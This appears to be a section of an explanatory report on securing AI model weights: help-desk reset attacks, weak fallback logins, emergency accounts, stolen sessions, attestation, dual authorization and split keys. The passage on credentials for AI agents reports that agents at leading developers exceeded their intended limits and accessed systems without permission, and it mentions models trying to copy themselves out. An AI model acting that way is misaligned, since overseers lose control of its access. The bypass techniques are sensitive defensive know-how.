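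### When two weak factors are worth having

Two weak factors are worth having if the attacker needs separate operations to defeat them, the verifier requires both, and people who fail don't get an easier way in. The voice check and code don't meet the first condition. Suppose the company replaced the voice check with a certificate stored on the employee's work laptop, and an attacker could use the certificate in 40% of cases, whether or not there was a call. The certificate would be no stronger than the voice check on average, but the chance of defeating both factors would fall from 0.096 to 0.048.

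That is still almost five times the failure rate of the security key alone. For a researcher who can reach model weights, the company should therefore buy the key first, then consider whether a second factor would still stop an attack that defeats the key. Pairs of weak factors make more sense where a key won't work, such as on an old system that accepts only typed passwords and codes.

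## Ways in that skip the factors

A security key does little to protect a researcher's account if a stranger can persuade the help desk to replace it. An account is only as secure as the easiest way into it. Besides the login page, an attacker can use account recovery, old login methods, emergency accounts, stolen session tokens, apps the researcher has authorized, or the credentials of programs that run unattended.

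RAND lists alternative, less secure authentication schemes as one way to steal weights. Its examples are the procedure for someone who has lost a security key, urgent access without the usual authorization, and an administrator's access to another user's account. RAND says these routes aren't inherently weaker than the main login, but companies often neglect them. An attacker has to search methodically to find a neglected route, but using it should then be fairly easy.

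### A strong key and a weak help desk

Suppose an attacker gets past a researcher's security key with probability 0.01. The help desk will replace the key for any caller who passes a voice check and reads out a one-time code, which the attacker manages with probability 0.096, the joint figure calculated earlier for that pair. The account is safe only if both routes hold. If they fail independently, the attacker gets in with probability

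1 − (0.99 × 0.904) ≈ 0.105

The account is therefore about ten times easier to take over than the key alone would suggest. Improving the key barely helps:

| Change | Key fails | Help desk fails | Attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.105 |
| A key that fails a tenth as often | 0.001 | 0.096 | 0.097 |
| A help desk that fails half as often | 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| No replacement of keys by phone | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

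Independence matters much less when an attacker can get in by either beating the key or fooling the help desk than when a login requires both factors. The attacker's chance of getting in ranges from 0.096, if everyone who can beat the key can also fool the help desk, to 0.106, if nobody can do both.

Small weaknesses also add up. Five neglected routes that each fail with probability 0.02 give an attacker the same 0.096 chance as this help desk, if they fail independently. Risk also rises with the number of people who have access. If ten researchers can reach the weights and the attacker tries each account once, the chance of getting into at least one is about 67%, assuming the attempts are independent and nobody notices the early failures.

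### MGM Resorts and the Co-op

Okta's *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023) reports that callers asked service desks at several of Okta's US customers to reset every authentication factor for highly privileged users. The staff removed the factors, so the callers didn't have to defeat them.

In September 2023, an attack disrupted MGM Resorts' casinos and hotels. The attackers got in by tricking the IT service desk, according to a cybersecurity executive familiar with the investigation, cited in The Star's *MGM Resorts hackers broke in after tricking IT service desk* (2023). Infosecurity Magazine's *Inside the Scattered Spider Playbook* says they reportedly used LinkedIn to pick an employee to impersonate. An Okta spokesperson told TechTarget that MGM was the fifth victim of the campaign described in Okta's warning, and that Caesars, another casino company, was one of the first four. Palmeri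 (2023), in *MGM Resort’s devastating computer hacking that shut down many casino and hotel*, says MGM lost $100 million in profits. Much of this account comes from Okta, which has an interest in blaming its customers' help desks rather than its own product.

The evidence is better for an attack on the Co-op, a British retailer, because its chief digital information officer, Rob Elsey, described it to Parliament. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), he said the attackers impersonated an employee and answered several security questions correctly. The Co-op then reset the employee's account. About an hour later, on April 25, 2025, the attackers began using it maliciously.

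Elsey said the Co-op's systems detected this within minutes and restricted the account. Staff spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts and then cut off remote access. The following Thursday, software inside the network tried to contact a website the attackers controlled. The Co-op blocked the traffic, rebuilt about 40 key systems and restored service around 14 days later. It stopped the attackers from deploying ransomware, but they had already copied members' names, addresses, contact details and dates of birth. Elsey had no obvious reason to invent a failed identity check, though he did have reason to emphasize his team's speed.

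A similar delay could give an attacker enough time to steal a model. A 10-gigabit connection can carry 4.5 terabytes in an hour, and frontier models are terabytes in size. If the reset account could read the weights and nothing limited outgoing traffic, the attacker might finish copying them before the first alarm.

Security questions are a poor check because attackers can research the answers. Infosecurity Magazine lists company websites, social media and data from earlier breaches as sources. It also cites a warning from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that the Scattered Spider group persuades service desks to reset credentials and transfer authenticators. Better training would help somewhat, but an agent whose job is to restore access will always feel pressure to believe the caller. It is safer not to let agents restore this kind of access by phone.

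### Making recovery as strict as enrollment

The simplest improvement is to reduce how often anyone needs recovery. If each security key has a 5% chance of going missing in a year, a company with 200 researchers and one key each would handle about ten recoveries a year. If each researcher also registers a spare in advance and keeps it somewhere else, and the losses are independent, only about one researcher in the whole company would lose both keys every two years. The company can then make recovery slow and inconvenient.

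That procedure can repeat the identity check from enrollment. The researcher comes to an office, and someone compares her with her passport and the photograph in her file before registering a new key. Knowing the answers to her security questions would not help a thief pass this check. Remote employees would have to travel, or visit a trusted representative nearby.

After the 2023 attacks, Okta recommended a lighter check before a reset, which TechTarget reporter Waldman describes as visual verification combined with approval from the employee's line manager. The manager's approval adds a separate obstacle only if the manager checks the request through a channel the attacker doesn't control. Visual verification over a video call is weaker than meeting in person, because an attacker may be able to inject a synthetic face into the call.

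#### Delay and notice

A company can also delay activating a new authenticator and notify the account's owner of the request in the meantime. Suppose the delay is 24 hours, and the real researcher sees the notice and objects nine times out of ten. The help desk's failure rate in the earlier example then drops from 0.096 to 0.0096, and the attacker's overall chance of success falls from 0.105 to about 0.02.

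An email notice about a newly enrolled device helps only if the account holder sees it. Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters flip the script on MFA in new data theft attacks* (2026) reports that in at least one intrusion from the January 2026 phone campaign, the attackers deleted the email that told the victim about the device they had enrolled. They could do this because they were already in the account when the email arrived.

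An attacker who has only fooled the help desk isn't inside the account yet, so a notice sent before the new key works is harder to suppress. The company should still send it to more than one place, such as the researcher's existing devices, her manager and the security team. Attackers may make the request while she is on vacation, when a rule that treats silence as consent would help them. For accounts that can reach weights, the company could require her to confirm in person and keep the delay before the key works as an extra precaution.

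#### No recovery at all

RAND's measures for SL5 go furthest by ruling out any alternative access or key retrieval for keys that protect the weights. If someone loses the password or security key, the data "are lost forever" and nobody can restore access, so an attacker cannot persuade a help desk to do it.

The cost is that an accident can destroy what the company was protecting. A lost key could make a model that cost tens of millions of dollars unreadable. The company can reduce this risk by giving several people their own keys from the start, each under the same strict rules, but every additional holder is another target. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of losing access in a year, and an attacker has a 0.5% chance of defeating each holder, all independently:

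| Key holders | Chance that all of them lose access | Chance that the attacker defeats at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 1.5% |

In this example, the second holder removes nearly all the risk of loss, and a third adds more exposure than protection. The figures hold only if no single event destroys all the keys, so the holders shouldn't keep them in the same safe.

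RAND's rule is better suited to a few encryption keys than to everyday accounts. If a researcher loses the key to her email, the company can check her passport and issue another. The rule makes sense when a successful impersonation would be worse than permanently losing the data, and a developer may reasonably disagree with RAND about which data that applies to.

### Old logins that never ask for a second factor

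A company may require a security key on its main login page while an older service still accepts a password alone. RAND cites an attack on the software company Citrix in which attackers tried common passwords through IMAP, an old protocol that programs use to collect email. A traditional IMAP login takes only a username and password and has no step for a security key, so the attackers didn't need to defeat the second factor.

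Interfaces for technical staff can also lack authentication, since fewer people examine them. RAND reports that hundreds of organizations, including Tesla, left the administration consoles for their Kubernetes clusters open to the internet without a password. For an AI developer, an open console would be worse than a weak email login, because it could let a stranger start programs on the machines that hold the weights.

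To find these routes, an auditor can list every service that accepts a company identity and record what each one requires for login. The auditor can also check login records for successful logins without a security key, which show that another route exists. The company can then turn off the old protocol or place it behind a service that requires the key. An exception for one old program should apply to a single account with few permissions and have an end date.

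### Emergency access

Some accounts are meant to bypass the usual controls. If the identity provider fails, administrators may not be able to log in to repair it, so many companies keep a "break glass" account for emergencies. Experts told RAND that even in systems with many layers of defense, some people in operations, legal or law enforcement roles may have this kind of access, sometimes including all the relevant encryption keys.

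RAND is particularly concerned about these accounts because they bypass many defenses at once, they often give access that is hard to get any other way, and some of the departments that hold them know little about technology and are easier to attack. In a fault tree, the compromise of an emergency account with access to the weights is a single-event cut set, meaning that it is enough by itself to expose the weights, however many factors protect the ordinary login.

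A company can limit what the emergency account can do. Most emergencies require someone to stop a job, restart a service or restore a setting, and none of these requires reading the weights. An account that can shut down the cluster but can't export a file would be enough for nearly all of them. The company can keep the account's security keys in a sealed container, sound an alarm whenever anyone uses the account, and replace the credentials afterward. It also has to test the account occasionally, because staff who find it broken during an outage will improvise a less secure way in.

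At SL5, RAND puts security well ahead of availability. Staff may not break a security policy even when the system is down. For example, they may not connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix a critical fault. Few companies would accept that for a service with paying customers, but it is easier to accept for an isolated research network, where an outage delays work without cutting off the public.

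### Stolen sessions

An attacker who obtains a session token after a researcher logs in doesn't need her authentication factors. The Hacker News' *Fake IT Calls Target Executives in Microsoft 365 Data Theft and Extortion* (2026) describes a group, PREY-0058, that combines fake IT support calls with relay attacks that capture session tokens. The group uses the tokens to steal data from Microsoft 365 and other online services for extortion.

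A device-bound session makes a copied token much less useful. The details vary, but a typical design works like this:

1. After the login, the browser asks a protected chip in the laptop to create a key pair, and sends the public key to the server.
2. The server links the session to that public key and issues a token that lasts a few minutes.
3. When the token expires, the server sends a random challenge. The chip signs it, and the server issues another short-lived token if the signature is valid.

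A thief who copies the token to another computer can use it for a few minutes at most, because that computer can't sign the next challenge. Malware on the researcher's own laptop can still use the chip to sign challenges, or send its own requests through her browser.

Device binding also fails against a relay attack if the server accepts a new device at each login, because the server then links the session to the attacker's chip. The company can prevent this by accepting only devices it registered in advance. A login protected by a security key would stop the relay earlier, so binding is most useful against theft that happens after a genuine login.

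Short sessions are a simpler way to limit the damage. A thief who copies an ordinary token at a random moment can use it for half its lifetime on average, which is 12 hours for a 24-hour session or 30 minutes for a one-hour session. An attacker who relays the login gets the whole lifetime. Even a one-hour limit can't protect the weights by itself, since a program can copy a lot in 30 minutes. Very short sessions also interrupt researchers constantly, who may then start approving login requests without thinking.

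The company can instead ask for fresh authentication only when a request is sensitive. A researcher might read documents all day on one login but have to touch her security key again to:

- register another authenticator or change her recovery details;
- create a credential for a program;
- change who can read the weights;
- copy weights to another system.

A thief with only her token could read the documents but could not do any of these things. The extra check has to use the security key, because if it accepts a code, a caller who obtained one code can ask for a second, as Retool's attacker did.

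### Apps with permission to act for the user

Online services often let users give another application access to their accounts. A researcher might allow a scheduling tool to read her calendar, or a coding tool to read the company's repositories. She logs in at the genuine site and approves the request, and the service gives the application its own token. The application can then use that access without her password or security key, even when she is offline.

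A user's security key protects the login at which she approves an application, but not what the application does later. If the application is malicious, or someone breaks into the company that runs it, the attacker can use whatever access she granted. Depending on the service, the application's access token may keep working after she changes her password or replaces her key. An incident team that resets her factors but overlooks her authorized applications may leave the intruder a way back in.

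In Computer Weekly's *Wave of ShinyHunters vishing attacks spreading fast*, Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, recommends strict policies on which applications users may authorize. He also advises administrators to watch for unusual requests from programs and for unauthorized device enrollments. An AI developer could let researchers choose only from an approved list, give each application the narrowest permission that works, and set that permission to expire. An outside application does not need permission to read model weights just because the person who installed it does.

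### Programs and accelerators

A program that runs unattended can't present human factors, so the usual shortcut is to give it a stored secret, such as a password or access key. Anyone who copies the secret can use it. RAND cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes uploaded to GitHub contain unprotected secrets. At that rate, a team that uploads 10,000 changes a year would expose secrets in about 55 of them, although a careful team should expose fewer.

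Excessive permissions make such leaks worse. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including backups of employees' workstations that contained passwords and keys. RAND attributes the exposure to an access token that covered more data than intended. The token alone was enough to grant access, so an impostor did not need to log in.

Workload identity lets a job prove what it is without a stored secret. The system that starts the job can already identify it and where it runs, so it can issue a signed credential that names the job and expires within, say, an hour. The storage service checks the signature and gives the job only the files it needs. A thief who reads the job's code finds no password, and a credential copied from memory soon expires.

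This design moves trust to the system that issues the credentials. A cluster administrator who can start any program under any name can still get the same access as any job. The storage service may therefore need evidence about the machine and its software that doesn't depend on trusting the administrator.

#### Attestation and control IA-3

Attestation can supply that evidence. As a machine starts, protected hardware records a hash of each piece of software the machine loads. A verifier sends a random challenge to prevent replay, and the hardware signs the challenge together with these records. The verifier then checks the signature to identify the hardware and compares the records with a list of approved software.

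The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* applies this to the chips that run AI models. It adapts IA-3, an existing NIST control that requires devices to identify and authenticate themselves before they connect. The draft's version covers AI accelerators in Weight Enclaves, the isolated parts of the network where systems have direct access to the most sensitive models. It has three main requirements:

- Each accelerator authenticates with a cryptographic identity anchored in its own hardware.
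- Accelerators that work together authenticate one another before they exchange data, without trusting the host computers to vouch for them.
- An accelerator can prove its identity and configuration to a remote party, which can check that it runs authorized firmware before sending sensitive data.

The draft excludes the host because an attacker who controls it could vouch for a false accelerator. Current chips don't fully meet the draft's requirements. The draft notes that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the main processor, and that commercial suppliers don't claim their products withstand physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop, so the draft urges developers to approach chip makers during the design stage.

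Attestation also doesn't show that approved software is safe. A program with an undiscovered flaw produces the same valid records as one without it. The draft also describes how an attacker could combine individually authorized operations to send data out.

#### The Weight Custody Manifest

A developer may have to let a customer run a model on hardware the customer controls. In September 2026, the security company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this situation. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how it works. The weights arrive encrypted. The customer's system requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, the service that releases decryption keys. The main processor, and the accelerator if the developer requires it, then produces an attestation that covers the challenge, the running software and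 a key for receiving the broker's reply. The broker checks the signatures and looks for revoked certificates. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that system can open it.

OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence, because it runs the broker and the customer's software in one ordinary program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic verification of the accelerator. A developer that wants to rely on the standard would have to test the hardware it plans to use.

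The standard also does not protect against an attacker who extracts the signing key from an approved chip. The broker cannot tell the attacker's signatures from the chip's own, and no software test can change that. OPAQUE acknowledges that physical attacks on such chips are real. The EUCLEAK flaw created the same problem for the attestation keys in YubiKeys.

An extracted key defeats the hardware and software checks together, because both rely on the same signature. A thief with the key can pass off any computer as an approved machine running approved code, and then decrypt the weights on it. The developer can later withdraw access, but that doesn't recover weights the thief has already decrypted. Guards, tamper-resistant enclosures and inspections of the customer's site protect the authentication as well as the building, because they make the key harder to extract.

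#### Credentials for AI agents

AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software tools, also can't present human authentication factors. The easiest way to let an agent work is to run it in a researcher's logged-in session, but this gives it all her permissions and makes its actions look like hers in the logs. In 2026, agents at leading developers exceeded their intended limits and got into systems they had no permission to use. This is a strong reason to give each agent its own credentials, with narrow permissions.

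An agent that tests code might get access to one repository for two hours, under an identity that records who started it. It shouldn't be able to create more credentials, register authenticators or pass its access to another agent without permission. If the task requires a sensitive action, the agent can prepare the request and a person can approve it with a security key. The person has to see what she is approving, or the agent's prompts will become another cause of push fatigue.

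The SL5 draft keeps experiments run by AI models in confined environments with limited privileges, outside the Weight Enclaves. It treats a model that might try to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider threat, but leaves specific measures against misaligned models to later versions. Authentication can establish which agent is making a request and who started it. But a misbehaving agent, like a dishonest employee, logs in with genuine credentials, so the damage it can do depends on what those credentials allow.

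## Requiring a second person

No set of authentication factors will stop an authorized researcher from stealing model weights, whether by choice or under blackmail, because the factors the researcher presents are genuine.

Dual authorization requires two authorized people to approve an action. A dishonest researcher then has to recruit or deceive a colleague, and a blackmailer has to control two people without either of them reporting it. In a fault tree, {researcher, approver} replaces {researcher} as a combination that is enough for an attack to succeed. The company still has to verify both identities, but its main protection is now the difficulty of corrupting or misleading two people.

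Insiders have taken AI secrets before. The Indian Express reports that in January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee whom prosecutors had accused of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information on behalf of China.

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an engineer at OpenAI, with intercepting oral communications. The charge is still unproven. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarizes the complaint, which alleges that he hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room where he had no authority to attend meetings. *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that prosecutors later found dozens of recordings of OpenAI conversations on his computer, many of them about "what may be trade secrets".

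Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, his home country. According to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, prosecutors said in November that they knew of no evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government. They then told the judge that they had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge ordered his release on bond. He is not charged with stealing model weights.

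Even if the allegations are true, dual authorization would not have prevented the recording, because an employee can hide a microphone without anyone else's approval. Dual authorization works only for actions, such as copying weights, that software or a locked door can block until a second person agrees.

### From request to execution

Suppose a researcher wants to copy a checkpoint to another cluster for an evaluation. A sound approval process has five steps:

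1. **Request.** The researcher logs in with her security key and specifies the files, the destination, the reason and a deadline. The approval service adds a random number, so that no two requests are identical, and calculates a hash of the whole request.
2. **Display.** The service shows the approver the exact action it will carry out, along with the researcher's explanation.
3. **Separate authentication.** The approver logs in on his own device with his own security key. The service checks that he is a different person from the researcher, since one person may have two accounts.
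4. **Signed approval.** The approver's key signs a challenge that includes the hash, so the signature is valid only for this request.
5. **Execution.** The storage service checks that both people signed the same request and that the deadline hasn't passed. It then copies the files itself and refuses any second use of the approval.

A dishonest researcher will look for a difference between what the approver sees and what the system does. If the request names a script, she could change the script after the approver accepts it, so the request should include the script's hash. If the service gives her two hours of access instead of making the copy itself, the approver has in effect approved anything she does in that time.

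The approver's screen is another weak point. Malware on the approver's laptop could show a harmless request while the approver's key signs a different one. A company can reduce this risk by giving approvers a separate device that runs only the approval software.

An administrator may also be able to change the process itself, for example by creating a second account for himself or adding a friend to the list of approvers. These changes and the registration of a new security key for an approver therefore need two people as well.

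### Splitting the decryption key

When software enforces the rule, the storage service can decrypt the weights at any time, and only its own code blocks requests that lack approval. An attacker who takes over that code can decrypt the weights without corrupting anyone. A company can remove this single point of failure by splitting the decryption key among *n* people, so that decryption requires at least *m* of them.

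Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. For a key that needs two of three holders, it works like this:

- The company represents the key as a number, say 42, and picks a random slope, say 17. Together they define the line *y* = 42 + 17*x*.
- Each holder receives one point on the line as a share: (1, 59), (2, 76) or (3, 93).
- Any two points determine the line. From (1, 59) and (3, 93), the slope is 34 / 2 = 17, so the line crosses the vertical axis at 59 − 17 = 42, which is the key.

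One point reveals nothing, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. This is exactly true only if the arithmetic is modulo a prime number larger than any possible key. To require three holders instead of two, the company uses a random parabola, which takes three points to determine.

The choice of *m* and *n* trades the risk of theft against the risk of losing the key. The table reuses the illustrative figures from the earlier example of key holders. Each holder has a 2% chance of losing access in a year, and an attacker has a 0.5% chance of defeating each holder, with all these events assumed independent.

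| Holders needed | Chance that the company loses the key | Chance that the attacker gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 3, each with a full key | 0.0008% | 1.5% |
| Both of 2 | 4.0% | 0.0025% |
| Any 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.0075% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.0001% |

Requiring both of two holders makes accidental loss of access more likely than relying on a single holder. Requiring any two of three holders makes both accidental loss and compromise less likely than relying on a single holder.

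The simplest way to use the shares is to enter them into one computer, which rebuilds the key. Whoever controls that computer can then keep a copy of the key and use it without the holders. Threshold cryptography avoids this by having each holder's device use its share to calculate part of the decryption. Combining the parts gives the result without rebuilding the key.

Splitting a key has other limits. A share works the same way for any purpose, so a holder who thinks he is helping to restart a server may be helping to export a model. Once the system has loaded the decrypted weights into memory, the split key no longer protects that copy. A company also can't gather several people every time an inference server restarts.

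An approval workflow therefore suits routine requests, and it can record exactly what each person agreed to. A split key is better for rare operations with serious consequences, such as releasing the master key for stored weights. The key holders can also use a workflow to see what they are approving.

### Dual authorization and two-person presence in the SL5 draft

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* includes dual authorization as control AC-3(2), taken from NIST's catalog of security controls. Each organization decides which actions need two people, with emphasis on operations involving its most sensitive models or the keys that protect them. The draft allows either a split key or an approval workflow.

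For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian with SenL-5 clearance, the highest of the draft's five sensitivity levels. These levels determine how thoroughly a company vets and monitors its staff. According to the draft, dual authorization is particularly important because private companies have limited means of vetting people against sophisticated adversaries.

A separate control, PE-2(3), requires two authorized people to be present at all times in Red Zones, the physically hardened areas that contain the SL5 network. Only staff with SenL-5 clearance may enter unescorted, and a SenL-5 holder must continuously escort everyone else.

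Two-person presence covers some actions that approval software can't detect, such as attaching a device to the back of a server. But someone standing nearby may not understand what a colleague types, whereas an approver can study a written request. A company needs both controls because an attacker may use either the hardware or the software.

Neither control fully makes up for weak vetting. If a state has trained its recruits to pass the company's interviews and background checks, two SenL-5 custodians may both be working for it.

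### When two people fail together

Suppose each of two people has a 0.02 chance of being compromised, meaning that an attacker has recruited, coerced or impersonated them. If the two compromises are independent, the chance of both is 0.0004. If a tenth of each person's risk comes from a shared cause, the common-cause formula gives a chance of about 0.0023, nearly six times as high.

A shared manager is one such cause, because a manager who wants an export finished before a product launch can pressure both people, and so can an attacker who impersonates the manager. The approver should report to a different manager, and the requester should have no say over the approver's pay or promotion.

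An intruder in a shared team chat can study how two colleagues word their requests, then pose as either one to the other. The Indian Express reports that in October 2026 a security startup, Cathedral Systems, said it had gained access to Anthropic's Slack channels, including some where employees discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data accessed included some business contact information and basic account records. An approver who doubts a request should therefore contact the requester outside the chat, such as in person.

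If both people use the same laptop build, one software flaw may expose both machines. The company could give approvers a different operating system, but this helps only if the two systems don't share the flaw.

Shared identity systems and online services create the same problem. In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI said they had broken into multiple OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some internal systems, according to The Indian Express. A second approver adds little protection against an attack that works on many employees at once.

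#### Habit and persuasion

An approver can also fail without being compromised. Someone who sees 50 legitimate requests a week may stop reading them. If he approves half of all harmful requests out of habit, a compromised requester succeeds half the time. The probability of a successful theft is then 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, which is 25 times the figure for two independently compromised people.

The company can measure whether approvers are paying attention by occasionally submitting test requests that they should refuse. It can also reduce the number of requests by requiring approval only for unusual actions, such as exports.

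Persuasion is harder to guard against because both people may be honest and attentive. An attacker might convince the researcher that a customer urgently needs a copy of a model, then send the approver a message with the same story. If the approver asks the researcher whether the request is genuine, she will sincerely say yes. Her answer adds little evidence because her belief also came from the attacker. The approver needs to check something the attacker didn't supply, such as the customer's contract or a contact already on file.

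These measures can make approvers less able to judge requests. Someone from another department with another manager is less exposed to the same pressures, but may not know whether an export makes sense. An engineer from a neighboring team is probably a reasonable compromise. NIST suggests rotating dual authorization duties to make collusion harder, but with rotation some approvers will be less familiar with the work.

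### How many people can approve

A company may let any two people in a large group authorize an action, so that somebody is always available. But the attacker can then look for any two people in the group who can be corrupted. If each of *n* people is independently compromised with probability *p*, the chance that at least two are compromised is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

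The second term is the chance that nobody is compromised, and the third is the chance that exactly one person is. With *p* = 0.02, the results are:

| People in the group | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 18% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 33% | 6.0% |
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 100 | 87% | 60% |

Dual authorization lowers the risk at every group size compared with letting any one person act alone, which the middle column shows. But a group of 20 is about 150 times as likely as a group of two to include two compromised people, and that chance is three times the chance that one named person is compromised. In a group of about 11, requiring any two people to approve is no safer than trusting one named person to act alone.

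These figures overstate the danger if two compromised people work for different attackers and never find out about each other, but understate it if a shared cause compromises several people.

A company can keep a large group of requesters without letting every pair of them approve an action. Suppose three of the 20 are custodians, and every approval must include at least one of them, as the SL5 draft requires for operations on weights. The chance that the attacker controls a pair who can approve an action then falls from 6.0% to 1.8%, even if the custodians are no more trustworthy than anyone else.

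The service can also choose the approver at random. If exactly two of the 20 people are compromised and one makes a request, the other has a 1 in 19 chance of being chosen to approve it. An honest approver can refuse the request and raise an alarm.

RAND's experts disagreed about limiting access to the low tens of people. If any two people with access can export the weights, the calculation supports the stricter side, and even 20 people may be too many. But the result depends heavily on *p*, each person's risk of being compromised. If *p* is 0.002 instead of 0.02, the chance that at least two of 20 people are compromised falls from 6% to 0.07%. Some of the experts' disagreement may therefore be about how often employees can be corrupted. Only two of RAND's 32 interviewees were insider threat specialists.

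The experts may also have had different kinds of access in mind. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't require flexible read access to all its weights. Hundreds of researchers could query a model through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, while a handful of people approve exports.

### Anthropic's two-party authorization

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, published in May 2025, lists two-party authorization for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls. ASL-3 is Anthropic's set of safeguards for models it considers more dangerous than earlier ones. The controls mainly target sophisticated attackers not backed by a state.

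Anthropic described two-party authorization as an established practice at other security-conscious organizations. It also introduced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. These limits complement two-party authorization by slowing down a theft that bypasses it.

According to policy text quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, ASL-3 covered "basic insider risk" but not sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. It therefore would not have covered a foreign agency recruiting both parties to an authorization.

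Anthropic substantially rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new version keeps the ASL-3 measures, requires security to cover insider threats, and recommends that the industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8.

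Protecting weights from a chief executive is difficult because both approvers ultimately work for that person. Having the approvers report to separate managers doesn't help if the chief executive can dismiss them all. A company could split the key, give one share to someone outside the chief executive's control, such as an independent director, and require that share for exports.

### Delay and emergencies

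Dual authorization slows down work. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express. If a company handles 40 requests a week and each waits 15 minutes for approval, the total wait is ten hours a week. That is tolerable when people can do other work while they wait, but much more expensive when a training cluster is idle.

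Two people can approve some predictable actions in advance. For example, they could authorize software to restart a training run from its latest checkpoint on the same cluster during the next week. The software can then recover from a failure at night without waking anybody. The approval should name the cluster and the program, so that nobody can use it to send the checkpoint elsewhere.

In an emergency, whether an action needs a second person should depend on what it could expose. NIST tells organizations to consider the risks of dual authorization where public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. One person should be able to stop a job, disconnect a network or cancel a colleague's access, because a mistake usually causes only a delay. Exporting weights or adding an approver should still require two people during an outage, even when done through an emergency account,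 since an attacker can fake or cause an emergency.

The need to find an approver at night doesn't justify a large group. If each approver has an independent 80% chance of answering within 15 minutes, at least one of three will answer 99.2% of the time. Expanding the group to 20 would improve this by less than one percentage point, but would raise the chance that the group includes at least two compromised people from 0.12% to 6%. If any two members could authorize an export, those two could do it together.

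## Which attackers justify which requirements

Security keys, in-person recovery and second approvers take up researchers' time, and a company that worries only about amateurs can do without some of them. For its 2024 study, RAND asked experts how likely a single operation in each attacker class is to succeed with each kind of attack. The estimates are for an average technology company at SL1, where staff typically log in with a password and a code from a text message or an app. An attack counts as a success if it brings the operation closer to the weights, even if it doesn't reach them.

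| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering, such as phishing | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Weaker alternative logins | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Flaws in encryption or authentication | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 40–60% |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
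| Placing a recruit in the company | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

These figures are rounded expert opinions, not measured frequencies. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5.

### Amateurs and lone professionals

An OC1 attacker can spend up to $1,000, and RAND cites a phishing service that gets past multi-factor authentication for $400 a month. But RAND accepts text-message and app codes at SL1 and doesn't ask for security keys until SL2. RAND generally assigns a countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of succeeding with the attack it counters, so by its own method, security keys would belong at SL1.

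Codes stop the crude password attacks that amateurs can run in bulk, so they are a sensible minimum for ordinary accounts. But a company with model weights can easily give security keys to the few people with access to them. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* is even looser because it calls for multi-factor authentication for all access to cloud data and for entry to critical areas without specifying the factors. Text-message codes could therefore satisfy it for cloud data.

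A lone professional at OC2 has several weeks to study one employee. RAND cites Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers and used targeted phishing, SIM swapping and similar methods to break into Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta and Samsung. Against such attackers, a company needs security keys with no weaker alternative, and a recovery procedure that a persuasive caller can't get through. RAND's SL2 benchmark requires the keys for "sensitive interactions", which include direct access to the weights and changes to code that can access them. But RAND sets no rule for replacing lost keys until SL5. The help-desk attacks on MGM and the Co-op suggest that strict recovery belongs at SL2.

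RAND also wants users to authenticate with the key for every sensitive interaction, or whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since they last did. NIST's strictest level allows 12 hours between logins. Under RAND's rule, a thief with a stolen session token would have about a minute to do anything sensitive. A researcher who has to touch her key 60 times a day, at five seconds per touch, loses five minutes. Fatigue from so many requests may be a bigger problem than the lost time.

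AI may also be making small teams more capable than their class suggests. In its proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the US think tank IFP expects AI models to increasingly empower attackers with few resources. According to The Indian Express, the three Hacktron AI researchers who said they broke into OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026 used an Anthropic model. They also reached the repository where OpenAI kept most of its code. A team of three is closer to an OC2 operation than to the ten experienced professionals of OC3, so a company would be prudent to plan for attackers one class above those it expects.

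### Criminal groups and insiders

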